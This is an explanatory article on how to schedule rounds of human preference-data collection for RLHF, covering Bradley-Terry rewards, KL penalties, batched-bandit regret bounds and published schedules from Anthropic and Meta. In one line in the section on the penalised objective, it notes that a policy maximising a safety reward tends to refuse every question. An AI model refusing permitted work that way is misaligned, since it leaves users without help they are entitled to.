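# Collecting preference data in batches, with and without an existing dataset

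## The setting: existing, sequential and batched comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to people's judgements. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A developer uses many such judgements to estimate what people value in a response, then trains the model to produce more of it. Judgements cost money and people disagree, so it matters which responses the developer shows annotators and how often the developer updates the model while collecting judgements.

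Each data point is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Below, A is the Ramaphosa answer and B is the Zuma answer, and the rewards, probabilities and features attached to them are illustrative.

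### Four ways to obtain comparisons

In offline collection, the developer uses an existing dataset of n0 comparisons and collects no new labels. The dataset may include a comparison of answers A and B because someone once sampled them from two models. If the developer's current model produces a third answer, the dataset has no label for it.

Sequential collection is the opposite extreme. The developer refits the model after each comparison, so the next pair of responses reflects the annotator's last choice. Much of the theory comes from work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the results of its own choices. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the version in which the learner picks two options at each step and sees which one wins. Sequential collection is slow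 for language models because each label must be finished before the next comparison can begin. At ten minutes a label, 10,000 comparisons would take about 69 days of uninterrupted work, however many annotators the developer hired.

Batched collection takes place over R rounds. A policy, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. During a round, the policies that produce the responses stay fixed while annotators label a batch of m comparisons in parallel. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) requires the algorithm to commit to a whole batch and see all its outcomes before choosing the next. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) give crowdsourcing and clinical trials as reasons for limiting the number of rounds. Under their definition, a single batch amounts to learning from passively collected data, and one batch per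 observation amounts to sequential learning. A developer with a single round still has one advantage over an offline learner, because the developer can choose which models answer the prompts.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the middle option "batched on-policy" learning when it is applied to language models. Each round is the size of a dataset rather than a single training step, and the policy may change a lot between rounds. Strictly, "on-policy" means that the responses come from the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a looser usage for preference data, which also includes responses from the current family of models.

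The fourth way is the hybrid schedule, which adds rounds to an existing dataset. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) formalised it after developers had reported working this way. At the start of each round, the learner updates two sampling policies using the old dataset and everything collected since. It then draws m prompts, samples one response per prompt from each policy, and obtains m labels.

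### From labels to rewards

Nearly all of this theory needs a link between the quality of two responses and the label. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response a to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, a), and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If A has reward 0.9 and B has reward 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and annotators prefer A with probability 0.69, so about three labels in ten would favour the wrong president. The developer estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, labels identify only differences in reward, because adding 5 to every response's reward leaves every probability unchanged.

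The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles, in which people prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) cites evidence that human choices do sometimes cycle, especially in aggregate over different groups. It also points out that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of labels. This is weak evidence against the model, because even the true rewards would predict only 69% of labels if the model held exactly and every pair had a reward gap of 0.8.

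Their experiment is more informative. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a model that judges pairs of answers directly, both starting from LLaMA3-8B and using the same data. On the reasoning part of a benchmark of human-preferred answers, the direct model scored 94.8% and the Bradley-Terry model 87.8%, while on ordinary chat the two did equally well. Bradley-Terry therefore seems to be a tolerable approximation for some kinds of prompt but to lose considerable accuracy on others.

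### The penalised objective and the Gibbs policy

A developer who simply maximised the estimated reward would run into trouble. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a safety reward, whose maximiser tends to refuse every question. Ye and colleagues add that a preference model is accurate only near the responses on which the developer trained it. The standard objective therefore charges the new policy π for departing from a reference policy π0, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

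J(π) = expected reward under π − η · KL(π‖π0).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π0). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π0. The KL weight η sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, write Z for the sum over responses of π0(a)·exp(r(a)/η), and define

π\*(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/η)/Z.

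Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives J(π) = η log Z − η·KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π\*. So the Gibbs policy π\* is optimal, and J is lower by exactly η·KL(π‖π\*) for any other policy π. The labels do not determine a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, but this constant cancels when dividing by Z, so it does not affect π\*.

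Suppose the reference policy gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.7. The Gibbs policy raises A only to 0.49 with η = 1, but to 0.68 with η = 0.5 and to more than 0.999 with η = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments. At η = 1, a policy that always gave answer A ("Ramaphosa") would score 0.9 − 1.20 = −0.30, worse than the reference policy's 0.34. How good a policy is therefore depends on η as well as on annotators' preferences.

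Direct preference optimization, a common training method, solves the same formula for the reward in terms of the policy. The reward is η·log(π/π0) up to a constant, so the developer can fit the policy to the labels without building a separate reward model.

### Features, the covariance matrix and uncertainty

There are too many possible responses to learn the reward of each one separately, so the theory assumes that each prompt and response has d numerical features, φ(x, a), and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), with unknown weights θ. The features may come from the last hidden layer of a language model. Liu and colleagues list d = 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. Fixed features are a simplification, because developers usually train all the layers of a reward model.

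Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the feature difference z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) affects the label, so estimating θ becomes a logistic regression on these differences. For example, with d = 2, one feature could represent accuracy and the other caution about being out of date, though real features don't have such clear names. If A has features (0.9, 0.4) and B has features (0.1, −0.2), then z = (0.8, 0.6). If people care only about accuracy, θ = (1, 0), and the rewards for A and B are 0.9 and 0.1, as before.

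Now suppose the existing dataset holds 100 comparisons, all with this same difference. The weights (0.64, 0.48), which also reward caution, produce the same gap of 0.8, so no number of these labels can distinguish them from the first set. The two sets give different predictions for another pair, a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa" with features (0.9, −0.2) against "Jacob Zuma, but check a recent source" with features (0.1, 0.4). The first set predicts that 69% of annotators will choose Ramaphosa, and the second predicts 56%.

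The covariance matrix Σ = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over all comparisons measures this gap in the data. Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps Σ invertible. The uncertainty in a direction v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). With λ = 1 and the 100 old comparisons, the uncertainty is 0.10 in the old pair's direction z and 0.96 in the new pair's direction (0.8, −0.6), barely below the 1.00 it would be with no data. Ten comparisons of the new pair reduce the uncertainty in its direction to 0.30, while ten more of the old pair leave it at 0.96.

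By Cauchy-Schwarz, the error in an estimated reward gap is at most the uncertainty in that direction times the length of the error in θ, as measured by Σ. Xiong and colleagues use a standard result that, with probability 1 − δ, bounds this length by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²). Here B limits the length of θ, and γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of B. With B = 1 and d = 4,096, the leading part, √d/γ, is already about 325, which makes the bound far too wide for a practical error bar on rewards between 0 and 1. The uncertainties are more useful for ranking candidate comparisons by how informative they would be.

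*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) refines the matrix by weighting each zzᵀ by the slope of the logistic curve at that comparison, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. A comparison with p = 0.69 gets weight 0.21 and one with p = 0.99 gets 0.01. The second weight is low because when nearly everyone prefers the same response, another label adds little information about how much better that response is.

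The unweighted matrix contains no labels, so once the responses exist, a developer can calculate how much a planned batch will reduce the uncertainty in every direction before anyone labels it. The developer cannot calculate in advance which directions will matter, because that depends on which responses turn out to be good. The developer can use that information only if there are later rounds.

The same calculation can measure coverage, which is how informative the data are about the responses a given policy would produce. In this case, v is the average feature difference between that policy and the reference policy. A learner can then be pessimistic and judge policies by the lowest values consistent with the data, or be optimistic and choose what to try by the highest.

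### Regret and suboptimality

The two ways to score a schedule are suboptimality and regret. Suboptimality is J(π\*) − J(π̂), the amount by which the final policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π\*. Regret adds up the shortfall over all comparisons made during learning, usually averaging over the two responses in each.

If a learner makes 10,000 comparisons, each between an answer as good as A and one as poor as B, the shortfalls are 0 and 0.8, ignoring the penalty. Their average is 0.4, so the regret is 4,000. The policy trained on those labels may still be excellent. If the learner instead compared A with itself 10,000 times, the regret would be zero, but every z would also be zero, so it would learn nothing.

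The appropriate score depends on who bears the loss. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial for a severe disease with the testing of a face cream. In the trial, patients bear the effects of every wrong choice, so regret matters. The cream's maker finishes testing before selling, so only the final product needs to be good. A paid annotator is like the cream's testers, because reading a poor answer about South Africa does no more harm than reading a good one. Users of a deployed assistant are closer to the patients. Li and colleagues accordingly judge training by suboptimality and deployment by regret, and count both responses in the regret because the user sees both.

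Low regret during learning carries over to the final policy. If the learner recommends one of its past choices at random, the expected shortfall equals the average regret. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that keeping regret low also limits how fast the final shortfall can shrink. Suppose there are three or more options with yes-or-no outcomes, and a method guarantees regret of order ε(n) after n trials. Then for some ordering of the options, its final shortfall is at least (Δ/2)·e^(−Dε(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any worse one and D is a constant that depends on the options. The best attainable regret grows like log n, so the bound shrinks only as a power of n, whereas trying all options equally often makes the final shortfall shrink exponentially. A low-regret method does worse here because it rarely returns to an option that looked bad early on, and sometimes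 that option was the best one and its early results were unlucky.

This result applies to large n. For small or moderate n, the low-regret methods can still end with the better recommendation. The setting also has no features and no KL penalty, so the result is a reason to check which score a theorem uses, but it doesn't show whether any particular schedule is better for language models. A single paper can also give both kinds of result. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports a regret of order log T for online learning and, for offline learning, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the remaining suboptimality.

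### Notation, and what a schedule must specify

Papers define T differently. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), T is the total number of comparisons, and the suboptimality shrinks as 1/√T. Xiong and colleagues use T for the number of rounds, which equals the number of comparisons in their sequential analysis because each round holds one comparison. For 10,000 comparisons in four rounds, 1/√T is 0.01 if T is the number of comparisons and 0.5 if it is the number of rounds. The meaning of η also varies. Ye and colleagues write the KL weight as 1/η, so a large η lets the model move further from the reference model, while Li and colleagues use η for the step size of their algorithm.

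| Quantity | Symbol here | Symbols elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | R | M in Gao and colleagues; B in *Batched Dueling Bandits*; T in Xiong and colleagues |
| Comparisons in a round | m | m in Xiong and colleagues |
| New comparisons in all rounds | N | T in Busa-Fekete and colleagues and Li and colleagues; mT in Xiong and colleagues |
| Existing comparisons | n0 | n in Ye and colleagues |
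| KL weight | η | τ in Liu and colleagues; β in Rosset and colleagues; 1/η in Ye and colleagues |

A schedule sets the number of rounds and the size of each batch. The sizes add up to the online budget N, so R rounds of m comparisons give N = R·m. The developer may fix the sizes before the first label arrives or choose each one after seeing earlier results. Gao and colleagues call the first a static grid and the second an adaptive grid. The schedule also specifies two sampling policies for each round, for instance the current model and the reference policy. If there is an existing dataset, the developer must decide whether to use it in every refit or only to train the first model.

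The last part of the setting is a rule for stopping and for choosing the final policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe two kinds of stopping rule. The learner can fix the budget and accept whatever error remains, or fix a tolerable error and chance of failure and collect data until it meets both. Xiong and colleagues run a set number of rounds and then pick the best of the resulting policies on a validation set. They need that step because their guarantee covers at least one round, not necessarily the last, without identifying which. If the validation set consists of fresh human comparisons, those count toward the budget too.

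## How AI developers collect comparisons in rounds

The most detailed published accounts of real collection schedules come from Anthropic and Meta. About five to fifteen times over a project, the two companies replaced the models that annotators saw.

### Anthropic and Meta, 2022 to 2024

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using community votes as labels. It then collected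 new comparisons in three stages.

| Stage | What produced the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, usually generating 16 candidates for a reward model to choose from | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of models trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

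Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in about seven rounds, counting each of the first two stages as one round. More than half of the comparisons came from the first round. The online rounds were small, at roughly 4,400 comparisons a week. After each one, the developers pooled the new comparisons with the old and trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing to train the previous week's. They often showed annotators several versions of the policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied.

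Bai and colleagues also tested whether the later stages produced better data. They trained one policy on the 44,000 base helpfulness comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that later comparisons were more useful than early ones, but it doesn't show whether the extra rounds were worth the effort, because the models that wrote the later responses depended on tens of thousands of other comparisons that aren't in the mixture. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better during the project, which would improve the later data regardless of which policy wrote the responses.

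Meta's schedule for its Llama 2 chat models was larger and had the opposite shape. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. The batches total 1,418,091 comparisons, 45% of them from the last three weeks. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two model variants. Meta named only five successive versions of the trained policy, so the sampling policies probably stayed the same for several weekly batches at a time. The number of rounds, in the sense used here, was therefore probably closer to five than 14.

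Meta also had about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, over a million of them from StackExchange. It first used them to start training its reward models while the annotators were working. It then kept them in the training mixture because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help the reward models generalise. Existing and new comparisons were nearly equal in number, but Meta did not weight them equally. For example, the final helpfulness reward model used all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons but only samples of the rest.

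Meta at first trained each version of the policy only on the best-scoring responses from the version before. After noticing that the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems, it began adding the best responses from all earlier versions, and the problem went away.

Later comparisons were also harder to judge. As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators more often rated one response only "negligibly better" than the other or said they were unsure. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs where one response was significantly better, and on 55% of the near-ties. If two responses are nearly tied because they resemble each other, their feature difference z is short, so the label adds little to the covariance matrix. This offsets some of the advantage that Anthropic found in later data.

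Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). After each round, it deployed several models trained on different mixes of data, and annotators compared two responses to each prompt, each from a different model. Meta also made the prompts harder as the models improved. It trained each round's reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but trained the policy, using direct preference optimization, on only the latest batches, whose responses were closer to what the current policy would produce. For both the reward model and the policy, Meta discarded pairs that annotators had rated as similar. The table describing this dataset lists shares by subject, such as 82% general English and 7% coding, but not the number of comparisons, so readers cannot work out the batch sizes from it.

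### Monthly releases, model judges and continuous updates

Less is public about the newest general-purpose models. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same name) notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown.

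*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of a more specialised product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions over about 15 months, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, to make conversations more engaging. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal by comparing responses in conversations taken from internal tests and user traffic. The developers added each new batch of comparisons to the old ones and refitted the reward model on all of them. The paper's main text gives the dates of four batches from late 2024 but not their sizes.

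The table shows how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. It gives the share of labels in each new batch that the previous reward model predicted correctly, and the share predicted correctly after the developers added that batch to the training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Batch | Finished conversations: before → after | Live conversations: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57% → 72% | 50% → 64% |
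| 18 November | 56% → 73% | 51% → 63% |
| 29 December | 62% → 74% | 55% → 67% |

For live conversations, a reward model only a few weeks old predicted annotators' choices barely better than chance. Users and their prompts changed between batches along with the policy, so the table measures the value of fresh data in general. In a separate experiment on prompts alone, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. The newer prompts raised their measure of engagement among active users by 10.6% relative to the older ones.

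Other developers have moved much of the labelling to models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline in which people label a carefully checked set of comparisons over several rounds, and language models use that set as a guide to label many more. Between rounds, the developers look for comparisons similar to those that the reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence. In a second stage, two reward models select further data without human supervision. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains policies on 1.25 million prompts with reference answers, all assembled without human annotators. Open-source recipes often use an existing reward model as the labeller.

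The shortest documented rounds last a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours. Cursor infers rewards from what users do, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up message, rather than from comparisons. This signal is noisy, so each update uses billions of tokens of interactions. The cycle is short mainly so that the model learns from responses written by its current version or one very close to it.

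### What fixes the length of a round

A developer who buys human labels must sign a contract with a vendor and agree on detailed instructions before the first round. Vendors book annotators for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, according to Lambert's textbook, so a developer whose next model is late cannot simply postpone the labelling. A typical smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that developers throw out much of the first batches. Developers hope to see the model improve by week four or five. A team whose training pipeline isn't ready by then must keep paying for comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in.

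Quality control also takes time, and repeat labels are most useful in the test set when a developer wants to know whether a round has worked. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair in one dataset. When they tested a reward model against single labels, training on this dataset appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators had agreed, the same model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%, even though it had been trained on single labels. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not carry over from engagement, which is a matter of taste, to factual questions.

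After collecting the labels, the developer has to retrain the models. Ye and colleagues say they study large batches because updating a language model is expensive. In each of Llama 3's rounds, Meta trained a reward model, used it to select good responses, trained the language model to imitate them, and then ran direct preference optimization. At each stage, Meta averaged models from several experiments. A round can therefore require many large training runs, even if the new batch of comparisons is small.

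The last step is to check the new policy before people use it. Meta's character models had to pass automated safety tests and a red-team review before release. The developers also ran a seven-day trial of each update, typically giving the new model to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who kept the current one. Without the trial, version 12 would have looked like a success, because a reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts. In the trial, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Checks can be lighter when only paid annotators will see the model. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers that they might encounter upsetting content, and it asked some of them to provoke such content.

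Some of these steps can overlap. Annotators can keep working while the next policy trains instead of waiting for it, but their newest labels then describe an older policy's responses. Cursor can finish a cycle in five hours because it has no annotators to recruit or brief, its users typically react within an hour, and its checks before release are automated.

### The cost of a round and the cost of a comparison

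These steps divide the cost of a schedule into two parts:

total cost = R·F + N·c.

Here c is the price of one comparison, and F is the fixed cost of a round, including retraining, testing and briefing annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 for a human comparison, so the illustrative example below sets c at $3.50. F is an invented $40,000, and the total budget is $500,000.

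| Rounds (R) | Left for labels | Comparisons in total (N) | Comparisons per round (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $460,000 | 131,000 | 131,000 |
| 3 | $380,000 | 109,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 | $300,000 | 86,000 | 17,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 29,000 | 2,900 |

At these prices, each additional round costs as much as 11,400 comparisons. Five rounds are better than one only if 86,000 comparisons chosen in five steps improve the model more than 131,000 chosen all at once, so each comparison must be worth about 1.5 times as much on average. With ten rounds, each must be worth 4.6 times as much. Anthropic's experiment suggests that later comparisons are worth more, but it doesn't give a figure to compare with these ratios.

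According to the same guide, a model's judgement costs about a tenth as much as a person's. The labels in the five-round schedule would then cost $30,000 instead of $300,000, while the rounds would still cost $200,000. In practice F would fall too, since a model judge needs no recruiting. Even so, with cheaper labels, most of a schedule's cost depends on how many times the developer retrains and tests the policy.

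Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "deployment efficiency" for limiting these changes of policy. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) considers an algorithm that deploys a policy I times and collects B samples each time. Sample efficiency means keeping the total, I × B, small, and deployment efficiency means keeping I small. In the notation used here, I × B is N and I is R. The reason to limit deployments is the same as for language models, because someone has to validate each new policy before using it. One standard algorithm goes through half a million to a million policies while learning to control simulated robots, whereas the paper's method needed 5 to 10, which is close to the number of policy changes in Anthropic's and Meta's schedules.

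*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formalizes the idea as the problem of finding the smallest number of deployments after which an algorithm can return a near-optimal policy, and proves lower bounds on that number. Its definition requires every deployment to collect a similar amount of data. Llama 2's schedule doesn't fit this condition well, since the last weekly batch was 45 times the size of the first. With small early batches, a developer loses less money if the first labels turn out to be unusable, a practical advantage that the definition leaves out.

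## How many rounds are needed to choose among a fixed set of options

The simplest version of the scheduling problem has no prompts and no features. For example, a developer might have K finished models and want to find the one people like best. In the classical bandit setting, each trial tests one option and returns a noisy score, and N is the total number of trials across all rounds. Each option has a fixed but unknown average score. Its gap, Δ, is how far that average falls below the best option's, so each trial of the option adds Δ to the regret.

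### The worst case

Suppose a learner splits t trials evenly between two options. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it can detect a gap between them of 1/√t or more, but noise makes smaller gaps undetectable. If the gap is Δ, a fully adaptive learner can therefore drop the worse option after about 1/Δ² trials, while a learner that works in rounds must wait for the current round to end.

Let t_k be the number of trials completed by the end of round k, so that t_R = N. The most harmful gap is one just too small to detect at the end of a round, about 1/√t_k. The learner then keeps testing the worse option until the end of the next round, for a regret of about t_{k+1}/√t_k. In the first round the learner knows nothing, so a gap of 1 costs about t_1. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, choose the end points so that all these losses are about equal. If the common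 loss is a, then

t_1 = a and t_{k+1} = a·√t_k.

This gives t_2 = a^(3/2), t_3 = a^(7/4) and, in general, t_k = a^(2−2^(1−k)). Because the last round ends at N, a = N^(1/(2−2^(1−R))).

With K options, each gets only t/K of t trials, so the smallest detectable gap rises to √(K/t) and the regret grows by a factor of √K. Gao and colleagues prove that a simple elimination method achieves a rate of √K·N^(1/(2−2^(1−R))), up to logarithmic factors. In each round before the last, the learner tests all surviving options equally often, then drops those whose averages are clearly below the best. In the last round, the learner uses only the option with the highest average. Their analysis allows gaps as large as √K. If no gap exceeds 1, a larger first round improves the two-round rate from K^(1/2)·N^(2/3) to K^(1/3)·N^(2/3).

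The table shows the schedules for N = 1,000,000, leaving K aside.

| Rounds | Trials completed by the end of each round | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 | 1,250 |
| Full adaptivity | – | 1,000 |

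With a million trials, the second round reduces the regret by a factor of 100, while the fifth reduces it by about a fifth. The exponent 1/(2−2^(1−R)) equals 1/2 + 1/(2^(R+1) − 2), so working in R rounds multiplies the fully adaptive regret, √N, by N^(1/(2^(R+1)−2)). This factor is a small constant once 2^R is about as large as log N, or R is about log₂ log N. For a million trials, log N is 13.8 (using natural logarithms) and log₂ log N is 3.8. For a billion trials, log₂ log N is 4.4, so a thousand times as many trials would require at most one more round.

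The early rounds are small because each trial in them can add the most regret. In the three-round schedule, half of the first 2,700 trials go to the worse option, however bad it is. If the learner still can't tell which option is better after those trials, the gap is probably below 1/√2,700, or about 0.019. Continuing to 139,000 trials then adds regret of at most about 139,000 × 0.019, which is again about 2,700. With three equal rounds, the learner would make 333,000 trials before acting on any result, and a gap of 1 would lead to regret of that order.

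No other choice of end points does much better. To prove this, Perchet and colleagues consider two situations that differ only in which of two options is better, where the gap between the options is 1/√t_k. After t_k trials, the data look so similar in the two situations that any learner keeps choosing the wrong option with substantial probability. The regret in at least one of the situations is therefore at least t_{k+1}/(4√(e·t_k)), whichever options the learner tested. A schedule that makes this ratio smaller than in the table for one round makes it larger for another. Gao and colleagues extend the result to K options and to learners who choose the size of each round after seeing earlier results. Choosing sizes this way improves the worst-case rate by at most logarithmic factors.

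The end points in the table are rough because they omit logarithms and constants. Perchet and colleagues include the logarithms, which moves the first two end points of the three-round schedule from 2,700 and 139,000 to about 3,900 and 95,000, but they also omit constants. In simulations with two options whose average scores were 0.5 and 0.6, they compared five-round schedules with UCB2, a standard algorithm that updates about log N times. With normally distributed scores and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, the five-round schedule had lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 rounds. UCB2 did better in most other cases, but it can take much longer. For a medical study that measures outcomes after six months, Perchet and colleagues calculate that their schedule would take a year and a half and UCB2 as long as 28 years.

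### When the gaps are large

The schedules in the table protect against the worst possible gap, so they can test an obviously bad option far more than necessary. If the gap is 0.5, a fully adaptive learner soon stops testing the bad option and has a regret of about log(NΔ²)/Δ, or 25, again ignoring constants. A learner on the three-round schedule tests the bad option about 1,340 times in the first round, for a regret of about 670.

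To stay close to the fully adaptive regret whatever the gap, the learner needs end points that grow by a constant factor, N^(1/R). Six rounds would end at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a million. If the learner needs 50 trials to see the gap, the round ends at 100 instead of 2,700. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, prove that an elimination method of this kind has regret of at most

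9·N^(1/R)·log(2KNR)·(the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options).

Their proof sets q = N^(1/R). In round i, the learner tests each surviving option about q^i times, bringing that option's total number of tests to c_i. It then drops any option whose average is below the best average by at least √(2·log(2KNR)/c_i). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded scores is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − 1/N, all the averages are accurate enough that the learner never drops the best option, and an option with gap Δ survives round i only if c_i is at most 8·log(2KNR)/Δ². After the last round it survives, an option is tested in at most one more round, which multiplies its total by about q. Multiplying each option's total by its Δ and summing over the options gives the bound.

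For a million trials, the factor N^(1/R) is 1,000 with two rounds, 100 with three, 10 with six and 2.7 with 14. It becomes a constant only when R is proportional to log N. No schedule can avoid this, because the number of trials needed to detect the gap, 1/Δ², could be anything from 1 to N. With only R rounds, the total number of trials must grow by a factor of at least N^(1/R) during some round. If the gap becomes detectable early in that round, the loss comes from the trials that continue as planned until the round ends. Gao and colleagues prove that matching the fully adaptive regret requires at least about log N/log log N rounds, or 5.3 for a million trials. With that many rounds, N^(1/R) equals log N, so the extra factor is still about 14.

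The learner therefore has to choose which risk to limit. If the endpoints of three rounds grow by a constant factor, they fall at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. This schedule limits the damage from an obviously bad option but allows a worst-case regret of 10,000, compared with 2,700 for the schedule in the table.

Both schedules assume that the options' average scores stay the same. Esfandiari and colleagues show that if an adversary may change the rewards at every trial, the regret is at least of order N/R and the learner needs about √(N/K) rounds to match full adaptivity, or about 316 rounds for ten options and a million trials. Meta's character models don't fit the fixed-score assumption either, because their users and prompts changed between batches, though ordinary drift of this kind is much milder than an adversary. For fixed rewards that are linear in known features, Esfandiari and colleagues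 prove similar bounds with the factor N^(1/R).

Limited memory can also increase the number of rounds needed. According to *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a learner who can carry only W bits of information from one round to the next needs at least about K/W rounds to keep the worst-case regret near its minimum. A developer who stores every label doesn't face this limit.

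### Comparisons instead of scores

In a dueling bandit, each trial compares two options, and option i beats option j with probability 1/2 + ε_ij. An option's gap is now the best option's ε against it, and each comparison adds the average of the two options' gaps to the regret.

*Batched Dueling Bandits* gives algorithms for two sets of assumptions. The weaker set requires only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others at least half the time, so the other options may form a cycle. The stronger set requires a ranking of all the options and two conditions on ε_ij, the probability that i beats j minus 1/2. If i ranks above j and j above k, strong stochastic transitivity requires ε_ik to be at least as large as both ε_ij and ε_jk, and the stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than their sum. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. For example,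 if three options have rewards of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, ε is 0.19 for each neighbouring pair and 0.33 for the outer pair, which is between 0.19 and 0.38.

Under the weaker assumption, the algorithm works as follows.

1. In round r, compare every pair of surviving options q^r times, where q = N^(1/R).
2. For each pair, calculate the share of this round's comparisons that each option won.
3. Drop any option that lost to some other option by a clear margin, meaning that the other option's share exceeded 1/2 + √(log(6NK²R)/(2q^r)).
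4. Repeat with the surviving options until N comparisons are complete.

With ten options, a million comparisons and six rounds, q = 10 and there are 45 pairs. In the first round, each pair gets ten comparisons and the margin is 1.05, so the learner cannot drop any option. The margin falls to 0.33 in the second round and to 0.105 in the third, when each pair gets 1,000 comparisons. At that point, after about 50,000 comparisons in total, the learner will almost certainly drop an option that loses to the best one 69% of the time. A developer who pays for each round would skip the first, since it only delays the second.

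The regret is at most 3K·N^(1/R)·log(6NK²R) times the sum of 1/ε over the worse options, where ε is an option's gap. The factor K appears because the learner compares each surviving option with all the others instead of only with the best. If every gap equals ε_min, the bound grows like K²·N^(1/R)·log N/ε_min.

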